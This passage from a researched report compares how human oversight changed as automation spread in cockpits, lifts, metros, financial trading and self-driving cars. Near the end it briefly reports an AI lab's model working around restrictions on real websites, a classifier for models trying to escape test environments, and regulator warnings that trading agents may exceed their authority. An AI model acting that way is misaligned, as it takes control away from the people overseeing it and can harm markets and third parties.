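| Aloha | Two from 1971 | Arbitration, citing light traffic and fair weather |
| Frontier | Three at first, two from 1976 | Contract with the pilots |
| Wien | Three at first, two from 1979 | Arbitration in 1973, a strike from 1977, then a presidential board |
| Western | Three, still in 1979 | Followed United's example |

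All five airlines flew the same type of aircraft, so better technology cannot explain why some dropped the third crew member years before others. Labour agreements mattered more, though safety influenced them too. The arbitrators in United's case thought two people should eventually be enough, but that a third would make the aircraft's introduction safer. Aloha's arbitrator allowed two people in Hawaii and endorsed three for other American operators.

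### How the 1981 task force decided

In August 1980, the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, to fly with a two-person crew. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected. An agreement between the government and the union averted a walkout on March 2, 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Three days later, President Reagan appointed a task force and gave it 120 days to report.

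Its three members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force. They held ten days of public hearings, flew as observers in both kinds of cockpit and had independent experts reanalyse the safety data. On July 2, they unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety." They expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

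The main evidence was the accident record of American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in 74 of 230 accidents. The table lists these 74 as crew-related.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
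| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person jets had fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-person jets, but more per hour flown. The rates imply that flights on two-person jets averaged just under an hour, compared with nearly two hours on three-person jets, so two-person jets took off and landed more often in each hour. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747.

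They concluded from this that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews, but the data are too limited to show this. The published rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two people and 51 with three, so the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. The aircraft also differed in size, routes and age, and none of the accident investigations had considered whether crew size was a cause.

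Some of the other evidence favoured a third person. Two-person crews filed significantly more reports of straying from their assigned altitude. In 37% of the near collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to take evasive action, the third person had seen the other aircraft first. But these reports were voluntary and unverified, and did not directly record crew size. Three-person crews also reported more near collisions per departure, which could mean that they had more or that the third person helped them notice more.

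The two sides also disagreed about how to measure workload. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, timed pilots' visible tasks, a method that leaves out mental effort. Its pilots and the FAA's then flew a trial schedule like an airline's, with simulated failures and a simulated incapacitated pilot. ALPA wanted ordinary airline pilots to fly complete missions in a simulator, so that researchers could directly compare crews of two and three. The task force accepted the manufacturer's methods as the best available at the time, but recommended adding airline pilots to future certification teams and using simulators more.

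Two-person crews were already flying many passengers, which helped the case for them. In 1980, two-person jets made 42% of scheduled passenger departures, and American scheduled airlines had no fatal accidents in more than four million passenger flights. Even among advocates of a third crew member, most argued for an extra margin of safety and did not call these jets unsafe.

Pilots' views seemed to depend on the crew size they were used to. In conversations with the task force, those used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while those used to two-person crews tended to see no difference. This suggests that people accept the arrangement they know, though the task force did not survey pilots systematically or follow any who changed from one crew size to the other.

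### What long use of automation did to pilots' skills

The task force's figures included the Boeing 747 among aircraft with three-person cockpit crews. Its successor, the 747-400, has two pilots and an alerting system that monitors the instruments for failures and displays suggested responses. A second computer handles much of the navigation.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with navigation computers. Only two ever practised with the autopilot switched off and without the flight director, which displays the control movements a pilot should make.

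The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well. During arrivals, they missed a somewhat larger share of altitude and speed instructions when flying by hand than with the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they broke off a landing and climbed away. In one of the two manual conditions, they missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 12 of 32 occasions.

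The pilots found it much harder to keep track of where they were and what came next. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. None had recently practised this older kind of navigation.

The researchers then secretly switched off the alerting system's warnings and introduced faults. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, 15 pilots triggered the stall warning, half of them at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better.

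Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, without an earlier baseline or a comparison group with less exposure to automation, so the experiment can't show how good the pilots' skills had once been, how quickly they faded or how much automation contributed. The other pilot in the cockpit was working for the researchers and had been told not to point out mistakes. On a real flight, a colleague might have caught some of them.

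Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the sessions made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills only if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the study had only 16 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who are generally less attentive might also both daydream more and make more mistakes, regardless of how much they had used automation.

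The same 16 pilots also took turns monitoring while the other pilot flew. Their job included calling out as the aircraft approached each assigned altitude. They missed 35 of 142 calls, or 25%, and only one pilot made all nine (Casner and Schooler, 2015, *Vigilance impossible*). They made 82% of the calls when they had nothing else to do, but 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. When the researchers asked what they were thinking about, they reported something unrelated to the flight 36% of the time.

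Interruptions explain many of the missed calls. Similarly, people in the 1993 complacency experiment overlooked failures mainly when they had other tasks. Fatigue from watching instruments is an unlikely explanation, because performance did not get worse during these monitoring periods of about 16 minutes.

Pilots' daydreaming may have more to do with automation working well than with automation itself. In an experiment with 18 pilots, *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) found that those using more automation spent more time thinking ahead about the flight, as the automation's designers had hoped. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels of automation (18% and 21%). These thoughts made up 21% of answers when the flight was going to plan and 7% when it was not.

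Regulators had begun asking airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often before these experiments were published. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) cites an analysis that found an increase in handling errors, and encourages manual flying when workload is low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), three months later. Neither document was binding. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) goes further and suggests that pilots periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, but advises against fixed quotas unless scientific evidence supports them.

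More hand flying may not restore the skills that had suffered most, because a pilot can steer by hand while the navigation computer tracks the route and the flight director displays every correction. Eleven of the 16 pilots already practised with the flight director on, which Casner and colleagues think probably isn't enough to keep their instrument scanning sharp. The 2017 advice partly addresses this by including flight without the flight director and treating manual flying as more than a physical skill.

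### One pilot awake in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed reducing crews further by having one pilot fly alone during part of the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. Airlines could then carry fewer relief pilots. European rules require two pilots on all turbojet airliners and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

Pilots may already take a short nap in their seats, called controlled rest. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for EASA, compares this with the proposal to let one pilot fly alone while the other rests. Controlled rest lasts up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, while under the proposal one pilot would fly alone for two to two and a half hours. If something went wrong, that pilot would have to deal with it while briefing a colleague who had just woken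 up.

In simulator trials, crews whose single-pilot stretch ended early struggled to work as a team again. The trials showed no evidence that grogginess made the crews perform worse, but earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. Most participants also found it hard to follow the rule that a pilot who had just woken should wait before helping, and some called it unrealistic, especially if that pilot was the captain.

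EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports. The agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further. *EASA suspends research on single-pilot operations* (Dharma, 2025) lists workload management, monitoring of pilots' health and automated safety functions among the areas that need progress. In January 2025, before the findings came out, EASA had already moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It considers flying with one pilot for the whole flight "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*.

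This does not prove that the proposal is dangerous. Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well the planned cockpit systems would support crews, because manufacturers had not given them the details. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. In *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels*, ALPA accuses supporters of wanting to cut costs. Both organisations represent people whose jobs are at stake, though that alone doesn't make them wrong.

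For the American task force, it was enough that the record of two-person jets, which had made more than 19 million departures by 1981, looked no worse than that of three-person jets. EASA has no such record to judge, because no airline jets in Europe fly with one pilot on duty for hours at a time, so supporters must show in advance that the change would be safe. The step is also larger in one respect, because if one of three people falls ill, two remain to check each other, but if a lone pilot falls ill, nobody is at the controls until the other pilot wakes up.

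The experiments on monitoring can support either side. A second pilot who misses a quarter of altitude calls is a weaker safeguard than many people assume. Extra people don't guarantee attention either. Casner and Schooler note that in a 2013 crash in San Francisco, none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed the aircraft had become too slow. But a lone pilot's thoughts can wander too, and nobody else is there to notice what the pilot misses. The experiments covered descents and approaches, so the rates could be quite different in cruise.

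### Lifts and metros

By about 1900, passengers could operate some lifts by pressing a button, but large buildings kept attendants for another half-century. One reason was that somebody had to coordinate the lifts in a busy office tower, and automatic controls that did this well spread only around 1950. Building owners in New York had gained a reason to want lifts that ran without staff in September 1945, when lift attendants and other building workers went on strike and many office workers couldn't reach their desks. Nervous passengers may also have slowed the change, but their influence is hard to separate from the cost of replacing equipment that still worked.

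Automation has gone less far on metro trains, and most metro lines around the world still have drivers. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, but each train still has an operator in the cab. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Paris converted its oldest line to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012. A new line can be built driverless, but converting an old one usually requires new signals, trains and platform doors, as well as an agreement about the drivers' jobs.

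### What set the pace

The table's dates for airliner crews up to 1981 come from the task force's chronology. The other dates are commonly cited ones.

| Human role | Technology worked | Role first became optional | Role largely disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer on large US airliners | 1940, when a four-engined airliner was certified for two | 1940, but compulsory above 80,000 pounds from 1948 to 1965 | About 2000 |
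| Third person in the Boeing 737 | 1967 | 1967 | 1979, at all but two US airlines |
| Pilot landing by hand | 1965, on a passenger flight | About 1970, in suitable conditions | Has not disappeared |
| Second pilot on duty in cruise | Not shown to be as safe by 2025 | Not allowed in Europe as of 2025 | Has not disappeared |
| Lift attendant | About 1900 for single lifts, about 1950 for groups | About 1900 | About 1970 |
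| Metro driver | 1968, with an operator on board | About 1981–83 | Has not disappeared |

Reliable technology was necessary in every case but seldom determined when the change happened. Airliners could not change until certification allowed it, and the timing at each airline then depended on union contracts. Flight engineers remained on older aircraft for decades afterwards, because airlines generally kept jets that needed a crew of three until they wore out instead of rebuilding the cockpits. Saving money was always a reason to remove people, but for lifts and metros the cost of new equipment was also a reason to wait. The task force's findings concern accidents, workload and equipment, with little about public fear.

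Six rows are too few to establish a typical delay, and they are not independent, since the 737 was part of the dispute over flight engineers. Using these dates as base rates for other technologies therefore requires caution. The dates also depend on a judgement about when something has "largely disappeared", and a different threshold could move some of them by ten years or more.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember the lift attendant because the job vanished, but a transport company that tried to remove its operators and gave up is easy to overlook. The result of a single case also depends on when it is assessed. In 1950, this table would have listed the flight engineer as a job that regulators had just made compulsory, and in 1970 it would have listed United's attempt to fly the 737 with two people as a failure.

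## How markets moved from approving trades to setting limits on algorithms

Trading firms could hand orders to computers with little public debate, whereas airlines needed permission to take a person out of the cockpit. Regulators wrote many of the rules for automated trading only after it had become common. People who once approved each order now mostly decide in advance what an algorithm may do.

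### How an order reaches the market

When people handled every order, a pension fund manager who wanted to sell a million shares phoned a broker. The broker judged how many shares the market could absorb and sold them in pieces over the day. A trader agreed the price of each piece with a buyer. Anyone in this chain could question an odd order or wait if the price dropped.

With an algorithm, the manager or broker sets instructions such as the number of shares, the deadline and the lowest acceptable price. The algorithm splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders. Before each child order goes out, the broker's software checks it against limits on price, size and total exposure, and the exchange's computers apply their own limits. Staff watch the totals on a screen and can stop the algorithm, but they rarely see a child order before it trades, so one bad instruction can affect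 thousands of trades.

### The growth of automated trading

Some of the best public data come from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now). In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2019) analysed trades on CME Group's exchanges, where traders must mark each electronic order as manual if a person entered it, or automated if a computer generated or routed it without human intervention.

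| Automated share of volume | Nov 2014–Oct 2016 | Nov 2016–Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

Adding up the groups gives an overall rise from 65% to 70%, or about 2.5 percentage points a year. Growth was fastest in metals and energy, where people still entered many orders by hand, but trading in futures on the NASDAQ 100 share index became more manual.

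The definition of automated trading matters for oversight because trades count as automated even when a fund manager decides to sell and uses an algorithm only to carry out the sale. The automated share also depends on how it is measured. *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Proposed Rule on Automated Trading* (Massad, November 2015) already put it above 70% of futures trading.

India's stock market is following a similar path. Algorithms made 57% of share trades in April 2025, up from less than 50% two years earlier, according to Outlook Business' *Algos Have Rewritten the Script for Trading in India*. Mampatta (2026) reports in *On the way out?* that orders through brokers' dealers fell from over 60% of turnover in the 2015 financial year to about 25% in 2026. Part of that fall came from investors placing their own orders on their phones, so people were still deciding on those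 trades.

### Whether feedback overcomes reluctance

Haynes and Roberts point out that the share of automated trades may have risen because manual traders switched to automated systems or because firms that already used them traded more. The increase therefore doesn't show that individual traders changed their minds. Experiments can track individual choices more closely.

The best-known experiments are by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*. Participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Some first saw how accurate a statistical model was, and everyone then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it made smaller errors than people did. But participants chose only once, after a single block of feedback, so the experiments don't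 show what happens with longer use.

In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. Participants could use a computer that was right 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. They became less reluctant to use it as they received more feedback.

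People may be slow to adopt automation because they need evidence that it works, not because they are prejudiced against it. Suppose someone can judge a computer only by its results, and at first thinks there is an even chance that it is right 70% of the time or only 50%. If the true rate is 70%, she needs about 36 rounds with typical results to become 95% sure of it. If she only wants to win more often, she should start using the computer before then, but a trader with a client's money might reasonably wait.

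People can also become less reluctant to use an algorithm when they have some control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. How much they could adjust them made little difference. Setting an algorithm's limits might reassure traders in the same way, whether or not the limits would stop a serious error. None of these experiments involved professional traders, whose employers often decide for them whether to use an algorithm.

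### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

American share prices were already falling that day because of Europe's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

The company had sold as many contracts before. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reprints a summary of the official report, says that in the earlier sale the company combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts that way. This time the company set one algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

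| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini's price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes |

The 9% rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few buyers were keeping the contracts. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in less than six minutes after it.

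People had 13 minutes to notice the problem, but most of the fall came in the last four and a half minutes, and the final plunge took 15 seconds. The fall in the E-mini ended when the exchange automatically paused trading.

Individual shares fared worse. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically so that staff could assess the situation. This protected each firm, but when many withdrew together, some shares had almost no buyers left. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had grown nearly tenfold, so they could trade only some of their usual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, some at a penny a share.

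The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). It closed only 348 points down. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades but let many others at badly depressed prices stand, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The official report concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the algorithm ignores price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The causes remain disputed. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and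 to placing such orders.

A person authorised the mutual fund's sale, but the instructions were at fault because they limited the pace of selling without setting a minimum price.

### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

Knight, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. It had stopped using a piece of order-handling code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the function that signalled to this code when an order was complete, and did not retest the code. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened next.

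In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work. From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran the old code and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw a large position building, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when volume was high. The system kept trading while technicians looked for the fault. They then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too.

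Knight turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Warnings had gone unread for 89 minutes before the market opened. The trouble was visible throughout the 45 minutes of trading, but staff had no written procedure for when to disconnect.

Approving those trades individually, at one second each, would have taken a person 46 days without a break. Software could have compared the orders leaving the router with the 212 that entered it, but Knight had no such check. The account where the unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop an order. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, which would have passed $2 million in the first second if they grew evenly.

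The SEC found that Knight had violated a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) announced that this was the first case under the rule.

### The controls that followed

Regulators now combine limits on individual orders with halts for whole markets. The table shows the main duties in the United States and the European Union, where the MiFID II directive and its technical standards have applied since January 2018.

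| Control | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Brokers must block orders that exceed credit or capital limits or look erroneous | Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages |
| Trading halts | Price bands for single shares, and halts for the whole market | Exchanges must be able to halt or restrict trading after large price movements |
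| Shut-off controls | Many exchanges and brokers have them, and brokers need procedures for serious incidents | Firms must be able to cancel all their open orders immediately |
| Testing and review | Brokers must review their controls yearly, and the chief executive must certify them | Firms must test algorithms before use, assess themselves yearly and test systems at twice their recent peak of messages |

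The market access rule, the American duty on brokers, dates from November 2010 and was already in force when Knight failed. Within weeks of the flash crash, regulators had also introduced five-minute pauses for large companies' shares that moved by 10% in five minutes. A system of price bands called limit up–limit down replaced these pauses, as Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain, and took effect in stages in 2013 and 2014, according to the SEC Historical Society. It blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. If trading can't return to the band within 15 seconds, it halts for five minutes.

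Market-wide falls of 7% and 13% each halt trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). The earlier thresholds were higher, and the flash crash did not reach them. The current ones halted trading four times in March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examines those halts.

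Trading halts give people time to think, but they can also add to confusion. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds on August 24, 2015. These halts made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.

European firms must also monitor their algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average pace, a firm would build up about $12 million of unwanted positions in those five seconds. A person who reads the alert can reduce the damage, but only an automatic limit can act before the alert appears.

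### Did oversight disappear or move?

This report defines oversight as something people do, so a software limit isn't oversight by itself. But people choose the limits, test them and decide when trading may resume. Those who think oversight moved can point out that this work now protects every order, including the thousands nobody would have time to read. A price limit also works as well on the ten-thousandth order as on the first, whereas the testers approved more dangerous commands as a session went on.

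The industry's experience offers some support for these controls. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reviewed its members' controls and concluded that they were effective in volatile periods when firms used them (FIA, 2024). However, FIA represents the firms that would pay for stricter rules, and its conclusion doesn't cover cases like Knight, where such controls weren't used.

One argument that oversight has eroded is that limits catch only the kinds of error somebody anticipated, whereas a broker could ask why a client wanted to sell so much on a bad day. James Angel, a finance professor quoted by IFLR, warns that in fully automated markets "there is nobody monitoring things to ask if a price make sense." Firms may also lose the ability to take over, as in 2010, when staff who went back to manual trading couldn't handle the volume.

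Checking the controls can become a formality too. Knight's staff listed their existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but never considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Eight senior employees signed statements about the firm's compliance, and the chief executive signed a certificate that lacked the statement the rule required. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk traded on test data by mistake. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

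Regulators have also backed away from stricter rules for automated trading. In 2015, the CFTC proposed risk controls at three levels: trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades, and exchanges. It dropped the plan in 2020 (CFTC, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020) and adopted broader principles for exchanges instead. Strictly speaking, this did not relax oversight, because the proposed duties had never taken effect.

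The evidence suggests that oversight of routine errors in price and size moved from approving trades to setting limits. Oversight of whether a trade makes sense at all seems to have eroded, since no control in the table replaces a broker questioning the order. Measuring the overall effect would require the share of harmful orders that reached the market before and after automation, and no such data seem to exist. Market quality is only a partial substitute. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of it in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse. Good market quality in a calm year is therefore weak evidence that the limits are good enough.

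### AI agents that trade

AI agents can take over more of a trading decision than ordinary execution algorithms, which carry out a decision somebody has already made. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Greg Ruppert, an executive at the American broker regulator FINRA, describes agents that analyse market conditions, devise strategies and execute trades, with varying levels of human oversight. Ruppert bases this on conversations with FINRA member firms that are beginning to use or explore agents.

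In December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human validation and approval, exceed their authority, or reason in ways that are hard to trace. It has not required a person to approve each trade. Ruppert stresses that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so an agent's orders must pass the same pre-trade limits as any other order.

Those limits may be less adequate for agents, because an order can be small and sensibly priced and still be part of a strategy that manipulates the market. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025 that AI models might learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. To detect this, someone has to examine patterns across many trades, much as people who let coding agents run without approval prompts have to rely on checking what the agents did.

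Firms are starting to automate that work too. Ruppert's list includes surveillance agents that look for manipulation and insider trading, with varying levels of human oversight. If one agent trades and another reviews its trades, people oversee both only by setting rules and checking samples or alerts. Ruppert gives no figures for how many firms work this way or how often a person still approves an agent's order, so nobody can yet compare the pace of this change with that of automation in futures.

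## How accidents, safeguards and laws slow or reverse the change

Oversight of automation can also increase. After the flash crash and Knight Capital's losses, regulators imposed controls on automated trading that still apply. The effect of an accident is harder to measure in other settings. Drivers can also satisfy a new safeguard without watching the road much more closely.

### Public fear after two crashes

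On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. AAA surveyed 1,014 drivers from April 5 to 8, according to The Detroit Bureau. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that 73% were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up from 63% the previous December.

Each survey has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true rise was probably between 4 and 16 points. Tempe's contribution is harder to estimate, partly because a Tesla driver also died in a crash in California that month, as Insurance Journal notes. The December figure was also unusually low. Fear rose by only one point from the 72% average of AAA's three surveys before the Tempe crash.

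The data do not show how long it took for trust to recover after the crash. A year later, 71% of drivers were still afraid of self-driving cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019). The share had dropped to 55% by 2022, but AAA may have changed the answer choices in its survey. The Christian Science Monitor's *Self-driving cars still seem scary to most Americans* reports that only 4% of drivers said they were unsure in early 2017. About a quarter said so in recent surveys, including those that Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and InsideEVs describe.

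| Survey | Afraid | Unsure | Trust the cars | Afraid, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 4% | 19% | 80% |
| 2023 | 68% | About 23% | 9% | 88% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 88% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% | 82% |

Excluding drivers who were unsure, the share who were afraid was no lower in 2025 than in early 2017. The apparent recovery in trust after the Tempe crash may therefore be largely due to people moving from "afraid" to "unsure".

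The second crash happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Fear of self-driving cars did not rise in AAA's next national survey, so the crash probably added no more than about 4 points. Local opinion could have reacted more strongly, but GrowSF polled San Francisco a month before the crash and not again until July 2025. Support was 23 points higher by then, so any drop after the crash had reversed within 21 months.

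### What companies did after accidents

Polls can't show the public reacting as quickly as companies and regulators did. After the Tempe crash, Uber suspended its tests in four cities, according to Pew Research Center, and did not resume self-driving until nine months later, in Pittsburgh. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, and the lone operator in Tempe was looking at a phone. When the tests resumed, Uber put two people in each car again.

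California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the San Francisco crash, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept operating, and by August 2024 it was giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week across its cities. This growth shows that enough people were willing to ride, but Waymo had few cars at first, so the crash may still have deterred others.

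The best evidence on how long individuals check more carefully after an accident comes from business jets. After the Bedford crash, the share of flights without any flight-control check fell by about half, but by the end of the following year it had risen again by about two-fifths of that drop.

AI laboratories have also reacted to incidents with sudden restrictions. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower response to incidents earlier that summer, a classifier that detects when a model aggressively tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task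 and alerts a human.

The classifier gives a person something to check. The suspension is safer because it removes a situation that needed checking, but it also makes the tests less like real use, so Anthropic has a reason to restore access eventually. Two months is too short to show whether the restriction will last.

### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after cars using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and identified 211 in which the front of a Tesla struck something in its path. In 109 of these, NHTSA had enough information to determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and at least ten in 19. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*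 (2024) concludes that drivers were not engaged enough, although they had met Tesla's criteria for engagement.

Crash records show that a car using Autopilot could register a driver as engaged when she was not. Because the records leave out drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash, they can't be used to estimate how attentive Autopilot users usually were.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few safeguards reach so many people so quickly, but the installation rate doesn't show whether drivers watch the road more.

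NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy for Tesla's Autopilot recall in April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When the agency tested the update with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings started, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

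Those 20 crashes do not prove that the recall failed. They happened within four and a half months, and the same three categories of crash had produced 216 in the year to August 2023. On those figures, crashes fell from about 18 a month to between four and five, but the real drop could be much smaller or zero because cars received the update gradually, reports arrive late, and NHTSA had only begun to look. The agency also lacked reliable crash rates, because Tesla's cars automatically report mainly crashes that set off airbags or similar devices.

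Tesla later loosened some of its monitoring for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more capable system, which also requires supervision. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9* explains why some owners welcomed this. Glancing at the screen to enter a destination could trigger a warning, so drivers switched FSD off and typed while steering themselves. A strict safeguard can therefore lead people to do something more dangerous. But the relaxation seems to have gone beyond the car's screen. Electrek interprets a remark by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as a sign that the system now tolerates phone use in some situations. Fortune (2025) points out that texting while driving remained illegal in almost every state.

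In September 2026, a member of Congress cited 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The videos show that some drivers still get past the safeguards, but they can't show whether sleeping has become more common, because people choose which videos to post.

### Cameras and steering-wheel sensors

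A camera that tracks the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention than a steering-wheel sensor does. In AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), four researchers took turns driving four cars on a Californian toll road while a colleague watched the traffic. The drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked down or at the centre console until the car warned them.

| | Steering-wheel sensors (Hyundai, Tesla) | Cameras (Cadillac, Subaru) |
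|---|---|---|
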